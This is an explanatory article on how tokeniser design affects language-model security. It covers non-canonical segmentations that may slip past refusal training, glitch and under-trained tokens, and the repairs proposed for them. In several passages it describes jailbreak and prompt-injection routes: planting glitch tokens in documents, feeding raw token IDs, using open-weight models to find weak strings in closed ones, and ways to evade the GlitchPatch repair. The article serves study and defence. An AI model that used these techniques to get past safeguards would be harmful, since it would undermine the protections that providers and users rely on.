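# How tokenisation choices create and close attack surfaces in language models

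## How text becomes tokens and where an attacker can act

A large language model is a program that continues text, but it works on numbers rather than directly on letters or words. A separate program, the tokeniser, first encodes the text by cutting it into pieces called tokens, all from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary, and replacing each token with a number called a token ID. The model answers by producing more token IDs, one at a time, and the tokeniser decodes them back into text. In an example from Pickled ML's *Finding Optimal Tokenizers* (2026), the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-5 encodes " the token" as two IDs, 290 and 6602. Each token includes the space before its word.

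Tokenisation matters for security because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and build filters to catch such requests, using text that the tokeniser has split in the ordinary way. If an attacker can get the same request to the model as unusual tokens, the training or the filter may work less well on it.

### Building a vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began as a compression method in 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to language. Translation systems of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not produce any others. BPE starts from single characters and adds longer pieces, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word can still be spelled out from parts.

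The method repeatedly counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and adds that token to the vocabulary. The developer decides how many merges to make. Suppose the sample contains "low" five times, "lower" three times, "her" twice and "lot" once. The starting vocabulary is the seven letters l, o, w, e, r, h and t, and four merges follow.

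| Merge | Times the pair occurs | Next most frequent pair | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| l + o | 9 | o + w (8) | lo |
| lo + w | 8 | e + r (5) | low |
| e + r | 5 | low + e (3) | er |
| low + er | 3 | h + er (2) | lower |

The vocabulary now has eleven entries, seven letters and four merged pieces. Real vocabularies are far larger. *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* (Dagan, Synnaeve and Rozière, 2024) compares tokenisers with between 32,000 and 100,000 entries. Merging can also leave entries with little use. For example, "lo" stays in the vocabulary although only "lot" still uses it. Such leftovers are one source of under-trained tokens, which are entries that appeared rarely or never in the model's training.

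Many tokenisers, including GPT-2's, start from bytes rather than characters (*Between words and characters*, 2021). A byte, the unit in which computers store text, has 256 possible values, so a vocabulary that contains all 256 can spell anything, including scripts and emoji absent from the sample. Developers also commonly split text into chunks before merging, usually at spaces and punctuation, and merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. Dagan and colleagues point out that without this step a frequent phrase or a date could become a single token. GPT-4's splitting rule also allows at most three digits in a token.

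Other steps come before and after the merging. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) describes a pipeline in which a normaliser may first standardise the text, for instance by lowercasing it or cleaning up its spaces. The software also adds control tokens, which are reserved entries that mark structure. For a chat model, it writes the markers for the start and end of each turn into the text before encoding, and after encoding it can add others, such as one for the beginning of the sequence.

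### One text, many segmentations

To encode new text, the tokeniser splits it into its starting units and applies the merges in the order it learned them. For "lower", the toy tokeniser starts with l, o, w, e, r and merges l + o, lo + w, e + r and low + er in turn, which produces the single token "lower". The word "tower" differs by one letter, but only the merge e + r applies, which leaves the four tokens t, o, w and er.

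Standard BPE applies its merges in a fixed order, so it produces exactly one segmentation of each text, called the canonical segmentation. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) includes this property in its formal definition of BPE. *BPE-Dropout* (2019) introduced a version that deliberately skips merges at random.

The vocabulary permits others. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, define a segmentation of a string as any sequence of vocabulary entries that gives back the string when joined end to end. By that definition "lower" has seven:

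- lower
- low, er
- low, e, r
- lo, w, er
- lo, w, e, r
- l, o, w, er
- l, o, w, e, r

The vocabulary has three ways to build "low" and two ways to build "er", which gives six combinations, and the whole word as a single token makes a seventh. All seven decode to the same five letters. Encoding those letters always produces the one at the top, so the other six are non-canonical.

For longer strings, a program can count segmentations from left to right. If N(i) is the number of ways to split the first i letters into tokens, with N(0) = 1, then N(i) is the sum of N(i − k) over every vocabulary entry that ends at letter i, where k is the entry's length. For "lower", the values from N(1) to N(5) are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 7. The 7 consists of three segmentations whose last token is "r", three whose last token is "er" and one whose only token is "lower".

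The segmentation counts of separate words multiply, so two copies of "lower" with a space between them have 7 × 7 = 49 segmentations, and ten copies have 7¹⁰, or about 282 million. Growth depends on the text, and a string like "hht" has only one segmentation in this vocabulary. But Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Broken Tokens?* that with real vocabularies and ordinary prose, the number generally grows exponentially with length. In the conference slides for *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh and colleagues show a short string with 784 segmentations in the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 model. A long prompt has too many segmentations for anyone to check one by one or for a developer to train on them all.

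### From token IDs to embeddings

Differences between segmentations matter because the model receives token IDs rather than letters. Each ID is a row number in a table inside the model, which has one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding. If the toy vocabulary numbers its entries from 0 in the order they arose, "low" is 8, "er" is 9 and "lower" is 10. The canonical segmentation of "lower" then gives the model row 10, while splitting it into "low" and "er" gives rows 8 and 9, and spelling it out gives rows 0 to 4.

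Nothing in the table itself connects row 10 with rows 8 and 9. Developers set the initial numbers at random, or nearly so, and training adjusts them, so the model learns any relation between "lower" and "low" plus "er" from data. *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018) gives a real example from machine translation. One segmentation of "Hello World" has the IDs 13586, 137 and 255, and another has 320, 7363 and 255. Kudo notes that a translation model treats them as completely different inputs.

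Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* that a language model assigns probability to sequences of tokens, though people usually talk as if it assigned probability to text. Strictly, the probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that decode to it.

Each vocabulary entry has a row in the model's embedding table and takes up memory, which is one reason vocabularies are limited in size. Most models have one such table at the input and another at the output, where the model scores every entry as the possible next token. If the two tables are separate, they have 2 × d × V parameters in total, according to Dagan and colleagues, where d is the embedding length and V is the number of vocabulary entries. With d = 4,096 and V = 100,000, that is about 819 million parameters. A larger vocabulary shortens the encoded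 text, but the model sees each entry less often on average during training.

### Other ways of cutting

BPE has two main rivals, and they can give different canonical segmentations even with an identical vocabulary.

WordPiece, which Google's BERT model uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it picks merges by how much they raise the likelihood of the sample rather than by raw frequency. According to docs.rs' *tokie 0.0.5*, the manual for a tokenising library, WordPiece encodes text by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start, then the longest that matches what remains, and so on. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) applies this rule to "bananas" with a small vocabulary and gets bana, na, s. Longest match can split a word differently from BPE. With w + e as a final merge in the toy list, BPE still cuts "tower" into t, o, w, er, because e + r comes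 earlier in the list and uses up the e. Longest match produces t, o, we, r, because "we" is the longest entry that matches at the w.

Unigram, Kudo's own proposal, starts with a vocabulary that is much too large and estimates a probability for each entry. It then repeatedly discards the entries whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the sample, but always keeps single characters. To encode text, it picks the segmentation whose token probabilities have the highest product. If "lower" had probability 0.0001, "low" 0.02 and "er" 0.03, Unigram would split "lower" into "low" and "er", whose product is 0.0006, even though the whole word is in the vocabulary.

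Byte fallback lets a tokeniser built from characters encode any character missing from its vocabulary as byte tokens. It works alongside subword algorithms such as BPE, and Google's Gemma models use both. Some newer designs drop subword vocabularies altogether and have the model read bytes.

How a text is split into tokens depends on the tokeniser, so an attacker can send the same characters to two programs and have them work on different tokens.

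### The tokeniser comes first, safety training last

Developers choose a model's vocabulary before training and rarely change it afterwards. Dagan and colleagues observe that people who fine-tune a model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, generally keep its existing tokeniser. Code Llama, a model for programming, took its tokeniser from Llama 2, which had taken it from the original Llama. A model that reuses a tokeniser also inherits any weakness in its vocabulary. Developers can replace the tokeniser, but Dagan and colleagues found that doing so did little harm to performance only when the further training ran to 50 billion tokens or more.

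After fixing the vocabulary, the developer trains the model on a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. The developer later trains it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using far less data. In both stages the text normally passes through the standard encoder, so the model sees nearly every example in its canonical segmentation.

Geh and colleagues use this order of events to explain why a model might understand an unusual segmentation of a request yet fail to refuse it. They conjecture that pre-training is so extensive that the meaning of a text spreads to segmentations the model never saw, while the smaller amount of safety training may not spread as far. If they are right, understanding should survive a change of segmentation better than refusal does, which researchers can test.

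### What the attacker can touch

How much of this an attacker can exploit depends on where they can get in.

Most people use commercial models by sending text through a chat window or a programming interface. The provider's tokeniser encodes this text, so an attacker gets only the canonical segmentation of the characters they typed. They can still change the tokens by changing the characters. For example, typing "low er" with a space makes the toy tokeniser output "low" and "er" separately, because merges do not cross spaces. Misspellings, rare symbols and encoded text have similar effects. An attacker who is not the user can also plant text in a web page or document that an honest user later gives to the model, a technique known as prompt injection.

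An attacker who can send token IDs instead of text has more control. Some programming interfaces accept IDs, and anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can feed it any IDs they like. The attacker can then use all seven segmentations of "lower", as well as control tokens. Running the model also gives the attacker access to the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens, which the search method of Geh and colleagues requires and which many commercial providers restrict. A provider can refuse token IDs, but Geh and colleagues warn that some customers need them for fine-tuning or for computing embeddings, and refusing them doesn't protect models that anyone can download.

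An attacker has the deepest access when they can change the model's files. A tokeniser is mostly data: a vocabulary, a list of merges and some settings. Hugging Face's software fetches the tokeniser's configuration from an online repository or a local folder and builds the tokeniser from it. An attacker who alters these files before someone loads them changes how the model receives every later text. If the attacker swaps the IDs of "low" and "lower" in the toy vocabulary, a user who types one word gets an answer about the other. The victim is whoever runs the model, and they may have typed nothing unusual.

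An experiment that feeds token IDs directly to a downloaded model demonstrates a weakness in that model. It shows a risk to a text-only service only if some text makes the service's tokeniser produce the same IDs.

### Measuring an attack

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or replies for harmful content. The guard's tokeniser may or may not match that of the model it protects. LlamaGuard and Llama 3 share a tokeniser, for example, as do ShieldGemma and Gemma 2.

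Researchers usually report an attack success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the common version as the fraction of test requests for which at least one reply, out of at most K tries, passes a judge. Both K and the judge can change the result a great deal. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1%, going from one try to ninety raises that chance from 1% to about 60% without any improvement in the attack.

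The judge is often the bigger problem. The crudest kind searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none, even if the reply rambles or merely translates the request. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase matching overstated success by 0.48 on average. It also tended to rank attacks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

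The proposed alternative, the StrongREJECT score, measures how fully a reply serves a harmful request. A language model judges whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8, where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c are the two ratings. A reply scores 0 if it is a refusal or gets the lowest rating on both counts, while a reply that complies and is rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625. The model's scores were on average only 0.01 higher than human scores, and its ranking of attacks correlated with the human ranking at 0.85.

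An average StrongREJECT score isn't directly comparable to a success rate. An average of 0.3 could mean that three in ten replies were fully harmful and the rest were refusals, or that every reply was vaguely helpful. Some researchers convert the scores into a rate by counting the replies that score above a threshold; Nguyen and colleagues use 0.5.

A tokenisation choice opens an attack surface if it lets an attacker with a given kind of access submit an input that makes the model malfunction, or that gets a request past the model or its guard more easily than the plain wording would. The surface is closed when an attacker with the same access can no longer deliver such an input or gains nothing from it. A lower attack success rate is weaker evidence of closure, because an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, may still get through. For example, a service that accepts only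 text and encodes it itself prevents outsiders from using six of the seven segmentations of "lower". They can still change the spelling or spacing, and the restriction has no effect on a copy of the model running on the attacker's own computer.

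## Vocabulary entries the model barely saw in training

Anyone who can type into a chat window can submit an under-trained token without sending token IDs, because the provider's tokeniser produces it whenever the matching string appears in the text. The model then looks up an embedding that training hardly changed, and its response can be bizarre. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The model answered a question about the game studio Nitrome sensibly when the name was split into two tokens, "Nit" and "rome". Deleting the space between "The" and "Nitrome" produced the single token "TheNitrome", and the model started talking about curry.

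Researchers call a vocabulary entry a glitch token if the model fails behavioural tests on it, such as repeating or spelling it. Many glitch tokens are under-trained, but a model can also mishandle a string it saw often in training. Much of the disagreement over how common glitch tokens are comes from treating "glitch" and "under-trained" as the same thing.

### How an entry misses out on training

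The best-known glitch token is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported in a series of blog posts that this and other tokens made OpenAI's GPT models behave strangely. The embeddings of these tokens tended to lie close to the average embedding for the whole vocabulary.

A username can get into a vocabulary because BPE merges whatever is frequent in its sample. That sample is usually smaller than the model's training text and separate from it. If a name appears thousands of times in the sample but the developer leaves those pages out of the training text, the vocabulary keeps an entry that never appears in training.

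Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for under-trained tokens in two dozen open models, and their results fit this explanation. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's vocabulary but were trained on different text. SolidGoldMagikarp was found to be under-trained in both, but not in GPT-2 itself. GPT-J had 200 confirmed under-trained tokens, compared with 67 in GPT-2 XL. GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the same collection of text they trained it on, and it had only 10. OLMo uses the GPT-NeoX vocabulary but was trained on different text, and it had 178.

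A single document can create a vocabulary entry. The developers of StarCoder2, a model for programming, published the text used to train their tokeniser, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its strangest tokens. A long run of mock Latin came from a single file demonstrating how long a Java variable name can be. Several Swiss German words came from one list of solutions to a word game. To prevent such entries, Land and Bartolo suggest capping how much one document can add to a pair's count.

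Merging also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, like "lo" in the toy vocabulary. Once the longer entry exists, the tokeniser nearly always uses it, so the fragment rarely appears as a token in the training text. "TheNitrome" is a fragment of "TheNitromeFan", another username. Llama 2 has "gepublic", from the Dutch word "gepubliceerd" (published). Rakuten 7B, a model with extra Japanese entries, has the name of Waseda University without its first character.

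The rule that splits text into chunks can make an already rare string even rarer as a token. OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use, allows a token to start with a punctuation mark, and one result is the entry "$PostalCodesNL". The tokeniser produces this entry only if the preceding characters leave the dollar sign attached to the rest of the string, and a space in front can change the outcome.

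### Finding neglected entries in the weights

Land and Bartolo's method starts with the tokeniser alone, decoding each vocabulary entry to text and encoding that text again. If the same ID doesn't come back, ordinary text never produces the entry, and they call it unreachable. Command R, a model from their own company, Cohere, had more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, all added by hand and untrained. Unreachable entries matter only if an attacker can send token IDs directly. Land and Bartolo exclude them from the later steps, along with entries that hold only part of a multi-byte character and so can't go into a test prompt.

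Land and Bartolo then examine the embeddings, using a method that depends on whether the model has separate tables for input and output. If it does, the training text changes a token's input row only when it contains that token. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks the model's numbers slightly at every training step. The row of a token that never appears therefore drifts towards zero or stays near its small starting values. They compute the length of each row (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) and suspect the tokens with the shortest rows of being undertrained.

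Some models use one table for both jobs, and there the length is a poor guide because every training step adjusts every row. At each step the model scores all entries as the possible next token, and training pushes down the scores of the wrong ones. An entry that is never the right answer only ever gets pushed down, always in a similar direction, so neglected rows end up pointing the same way. Land and Bartolo average the rows of entries that surely had no use, such as placeholders labelled "unused", and call the result u. For each row E they then compute the cosine distance

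1 − (E · u) / (|E| |u|)

which is 0 for a row that points the same way as u and 1 for a row at right angles to it. If u were (3, 4), the row (6, 8) would have distance 0, the row (4, 3) would have 0.04 and the row (4, −3) would have 1. The smallest distances mark the suspects.

Finally, they test the most suspicious 2% of entries on the model itself. Their prompts repeat a string so many times that a normal token would get a high probability as the next output. They confirm a candidate as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

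OLMo gave them a way to check the shortcut, because its training data is public. The embedding measures tracked how often each token had occurred, from the rarest to the most common. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable entries, 191 met the 1% criterion, and 175 of those were among the 993 most suspicious. Testing 2% of the vocabulary had found 92% of the cases. (Their summary of all models puts OLMo at 178, a slight discrepancy.)

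| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 0.17% |
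| Command R+ | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but their counts differ fourfold, so the count depends on the model as well as the tokeniser. The Qwen figure is probably too low. More than 80% of the Qwen entries tested failed, which suggests that many more lie beyond the 2% cut.

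### What an open model gives away about a closed one

The embedding measures require the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private for their main products. But the vocabulary is often public, and another model with the same vocabulary may have open weights. Land and Bartolo took strings that were under-trained in open models with the cl100k vocabulary and tested them on OpenAI's models. All the tested models older than GPT-4o failed on many of them. For Anthropic's Claude 2.1 they had only a tokeniser, so they looked for long entries nested inside longer ones, and some of those also caused problems. None caused problems in the Claude 3 models, which seem to have a different tokeniser.

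GPT-5 later showed the same weakness. OpenAI has used o200k, a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, in its models from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In 2025 it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model with the same vocabulary, so anyone can now examine the gpt-oss embeddings for suspicious strings and try them on GPT-5. When asked in September 2025 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 responded with a Malayalam word for "people", apparently because it had learned some of the Abkhaz word's meaning but not its spelling.

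In gpt-oss, by contrast, the longest rows apart from plain English entries include fragments of Abkhaz and Armenian and the names of Chinese gambling and pornography sites. Weight decay should have shrunk those rows if the model had never seen the entries, and there is no settled explanation for their length. A search for short rows alone would miss them. GPT-5 was asked four times to translate each of about fifty of the Chinese entries and name their language. It succeeded every time on 18 and failed every time on 19, while Claude 4 got all the entries right. A correct translation of an obscure site's name also suggests that the name was in GPT-5's training data, which OpenAI doesn't disclose.

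An attacker can therefore list promising strings for a closed model without querying it. The provider can use the same list for testing. garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, includes a test with 100 potential glitch tokens, on the reasoning that models with the same tokeniser are unlikely to be able to repeat them. Shared vocabularies can also carry deliberate faults. *The Trojan in the Vocabulary* describes a token that is inert in one model but disrupts another after a developer transplants it, while evading checks for statistical outliers.

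Evidence for newer closed models is weaker than it may look. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *GlitchPatch* that the problem persists in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, and cite a report for each. The GPT-5 report concerns the o200k entries described above. The Claude report, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, is a forum post about a short phrase in everyday English referring to text that isn't there. Claude often invents the missing user message and continues it. This may well be a security problem, and one commenter says it can get the model past its guardrails, but the words are common and nothing points to a faulty vocabulary entry. Another commenter attributes the behaviour to the model confusing its role with the user's.

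The GPT-6 citation is to a bug report about an endless repetition loop, which can happen without a rare token. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes Claude Opus 4.6 repeating the common word "are" for about a thousand tokens, and a reply calls this a known issue that also affected other models. The Opus 5 report is about a different problem, and the GPT-6 report isn't evidence of an under-trained token unless someone traces the loop to one.

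### Why the counts differ so much

Li and colleagues asked models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. They classed a token as a glitch if the model failed any of these tasks. Across seven models with three vocabularies, they found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 entries, or 4.3%. Glitch tokens tend to cluster in the embedding table, so their faster search method, GlitchHunter, tests groups of neighbouring tokens and concentrates on the groups with many failures. It used about 73% fewer queries but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

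Other researchers count only failures to repeat a token. *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) uses one prompt and counts any wrong answer as a failure. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) objects that the result can depend on the prompt's wording, and requires a failure on all three of its prompts. When asked to repeat the Dutch word "Mediabestanden" (media files), Llama 2 answered "hello world".

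GlitchMiner searches for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction uncertain. It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over many tokens. GlitchMiner estimates the entropy for a token's neighbours in the embedding table, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and repeats the search from the one with the highest measured entropy. In 2,000 tests per model, it found 980 glitch tokens on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking and 83 for GlitchHunter. With only 1,000 tests, Land and Bartolo's simpler ranking found more than GlitchMiner on one of the ten models, Llama 3.1 8B.

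Tang and colleagues run the same three tasks on every vocabulary entry in ten models. They count 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and 29,451 in Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, or 11.86%. Land and Bartolo's figure for the closely related Llama 3 8B was 0.43%.

| What counts as a failure | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under 1% on every prompt, among the most suspicious 2% of entries | 20 | 556 | 53 |
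| Wrong on all three repetition prompts, in a search of 2,000 entries | 532 | 1,164 | 302 |
| Wrong on a single repetition prompt, whole vocabulary | 4,743 | 11,733 | 1,020 |
| Wrong on repetition, spelling or length, whole vocabulary | – | 22,026 | – |

(Some of these counts are for the base version of a model and others for its chat version. In the third row, the Llama 3.1 count is from Tang and colleagues and the other two are from Fan and colleagues.)

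The 17% figure is a poor estimate of how much of the vocabulary the model barely saw. A quarter of those tokens fail only the length task. A model receives each token as a row number, without its letters, so it has to learn the token's length indirectly and can know a word well without knowing its length. Tang and colleagues reply that the models count correctly for at least 80% of entries, so the failures must come from something about particular tokens. That's fair, but a token can be hard to count for reasons other than rarity. Without the length and spelling tasks, 9% of Llama 3.1's vocabulary still fails. Some of these failures may be trivial, since Land and Bartolo often saw models return the right string without its leading space, which a test of exact repetition can count as a failure.

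Land and Bartolo's own threshold errs in the other direction. They acknowledge that some tokens pass their insistent prompts but still misbehave in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues tested for such problems with 2,000 glitch tokens in each of five models. They asked questions about a name containing the token, had the model copy a sentence containing it, and used it as an identifier in code. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one of the three tasks. Tang and colleagues give no matching figure for normal tokens, and the tasks aren't easy, so it is unclear how much the glitch tokens raised the failure rate. For now, the strict counts are the better guide to under-training, while the loose counts better indicate how many strings might cause a model to fail.

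### What an attacker can do with them

Some possible damage requires no harmful request. Someone could plant a glitch token in a web page or document that a model reads for a user. Land and Bartolo found a single-character token in GPT-4o that seemed to make the model produce its end-of-text marker, which would cut a reply short. StarCoder2's vocabulary lacks one of the 243 byte values that can occur in ordinary encoded text. Its tokeniser replaces that byte with the end-of-text marker, so plain text can produce a control token.

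It is less clear whether glitch tokens also weaken refusals. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each request. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 100. It rated an average of 23.4% of the replies unsafe (30.9% for Mistral 7B, 22.1% for Qwen3.8-27B and 17.3% for Llama 3.1 70B). The average fell to 6.1% after their repair, which replaces the glitch token with other tokens that spell the same string.

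The experiment didn't include the same requests without the glitch tokens, which is the comparison an attacker would care about. If the plain requests got unsafe replies 5% of the time, adding a glitch token would help considerably. If the rate was already 20%, the tokens contributed very little, and the repair must have made the models more cautious for some other reason. A second control, with an ordinary rare word in place of the glitch token, would show whether any odd string has the same effect.

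The repair provides a partial control because it leaves the text of the request unchanged. The wording therefore can't explain the drop from 23.4% to 6.1%, and the choice of tokens evidently affects how these models respond. The effect on the repaired tokens may be larger than the averages suggest, because about 13% of glitch tokens in these three models remained unfixed. If those kept the original rate of 23.4%, they would account for about 3 of the remaining 6.1 percentage points.

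An earlier paper by much the same group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports a much higher average unsafe rate of 96.36% before repair, falling to 2.87% after it. It also reports that glitch tokens from one model can cause unsafe behaviour in others, including commercial models and moderation systems. The group notified nine providers. It's unclear why the *GlitchPatch* test, which follows the earlier work, starts from a rate only a quarter as high. The choice of tokens or models could explain it, and so could the number of tries, since twelve independent attempts at 23.4% each would succeed at least once about 96% of the time. Until someone runs the missing controls, 23.4% is best read as the rate for a random glitch token in a single attempt, with an unknown part of it due to the token.

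An attacker could try many tokens and keep the ones that work. Search programs that build adversarial suffixes do something similar with the whole vocabulary.

### Removing a bad entry

Bad entries are easiest to deal with before the main training begins. Land and Bartolo recommend building the vocabulary from text that resembles the model's training data, and cleaning both in the same way. They also advise checking for unreachable entries and doing a small training run to find tokens that get too little training. BPE-dropout, which randomly skips merges, should give the model more training on leftover pieces, though Land and Bartolo note that nobody has compared it directly with the usual method on state-of-the-art models.

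One way to repair a glitch token in a finished model is to delete the merge that creates it, so that the tokeniser outputs its two parts instead. Tang and colleagues tried this on the glitch tokens of two models, and it broke more tokens than it fixed. It fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but broke 9.73% and 6.48% of the normal tokens, which are far more numerous. In Llama, the deletions fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300, raising the share of glitch tokens from 17.17% to 18.91%.

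The damage occurs because merges build on one another. In the toy vocabulary, deleting the merge that makes "low" would also stop the tokeniser from making "lower", which it builds from "low" and "er". In Qwen, the glitch token "rastructure" is also a step in building the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting the merge for "rastructure" splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on it. Deleting further merges to split the glitch tokens into smaller parts broke even more normal tokens and didn't consistently fix more glitch tokens.

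*GlitchPatch* avoids this by leaving the merges unchanged. After the tokeniser encodes the text, a small program replaces the ID of each known glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that decodes to the same bytes. "Infrastructure" keeps its single token, while "rastructure" on its own is replaced. Zheng and colleagues have found that models often handle such non-canonical segmentations well.

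Most of the work lies in choosing the substitute, which Tang and colleagues do once for each token, in advance. Their program lists sequences of normal tokens that spell the string, up to eight tokens longer than the original. It ranks them by how often their parts, alone and in neighbouring pairs, fail a few quick tests, and keeps the best eight. Each of these has to pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. The program then puts twelve further questions to the model and scores the candidate by

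U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02 × (A/8)

where F is the number of questions the model got wrong with the original token and now gets right, P is the number it got right originally, R is how many of those it now gets wrong, and A is the number of added tokens. Suppose the model originally answered 4 of the 12 correctly, and a three-token substitute fixes 7 answers and spoils 1. Then U is 7/12 − 2/4 − 0.005, or about 0.08. The best-scoring candidate needs more than 0.05 and must also pass four fresh questions, or else the original token stays.

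Choosing a substitute for each glitch token individually fixed 85.10% of them across the ten models, ranging from 80.50% in the smaller Gemma 4 model to 91.04% in Llama 3.1 70B. The average share of glitch tokens in the vocabulary fell from 14.88% to 2.27%. Tang and colleagues also tried simpler rules in three of the models, such as always using the two parts from the last merge or splitting the token into single characters, but these never fixed more than 54% of glitch tokens.

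No normal token got worse, because the program never changes a normal token's ID. A substitute could still confuse the model about the words around it, so Tang and colleagues asked questions about the neighbouring text. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. On four standard benchmarks, the program made a replacement in 489 questions, and the outcome changed in seven, improving in five.

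Building the replacement table took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and the delay for users grew by less than 0.1% on average. The provider has to rebuild the table after any change to the model's weights, including fine-tuning. About 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens, mostly single bytes and other very short pieces, have no usable substitute. The 85% score comes from the same three kinds of task that guided the choice of substitutes, though with different wording. On the question, copying and code tasks described earlier, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

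### Repairs inside the model

Other researchers leave the tokens unchanged and alter how the model processes them. *GlitchProber* (2024) adjusts the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes the input. It finds units that are almost always on, or almost always off, for normal tokens, and resets them to their usual values when a glitch token disturbs them. GlitchEdit, the repair in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, mixes the faulty token's row in the embedding table with the rows of normal neighbours, and needs no training. GlitchCleaner, from Fan and colleagues, adds trained weights, less than 0.1% of the model's size, that are active only when the input contains a known glitch token.

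Tang and colleagues compared all of these with their own method. The fix rates, build times and delays below are averaged over ten models, and the unsafe rates over three.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe replies (23.4% without repair) | Build time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 21.2% | 2.2 hours | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | Embedding rows | 58.39% | 8.8% | 4.3 hours | none |
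| GlitchCleaner | Small added weights | 70.73% | 15.6% | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | Input token IDs | 85.10% | 6.1% | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

The inventors of one of the methods ran this comparison, and the older repairs did better in another group's test. Fan and colleagues report an average fix rate of 86.88% for GlitchCleaner and 50.08% for GlitchProber on five older models. Their test was easier because it only asked the models to repeat the glitch tokens, and they had trained GlitchCleaner on the same tokens and prompt, with the correct answers. They also found that GlitchProber lowered one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems, with Yi-6B falling from 40.71 to 11.22, while GlitchCleaner left that score almost unchanged.

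All three internal repairs do little damage to normal tokens. Even GlitchCleaner, the worst of them on this measure, broke only 713 normal tokens across the ten models, or about 0.05%. *GlitchPatch* has a clearer advantage for a company that has already tested and deployed a model and doesn't want to alter it.

GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner, but far fewer unsafe replies remained after its edits. A model can evidently fail to spell a token and still refuse a harmful request that contains it, so a high fix rate doesn't guarantee safety.

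Neither Tang and colleagues, who compared the four repairs, nor Fan and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the repair. *GlitchPatch* left 3,681 glitch tokens unfixed in Qwen3.8-27B. An attacker who can download the model could build their own replacement table, see which tokens it misses, and type those instead of picking tokens at random. The 6.1% figure doesn't show how well that attack would work. An attacker who runs the model on their own computer could also leave out the replacement program.

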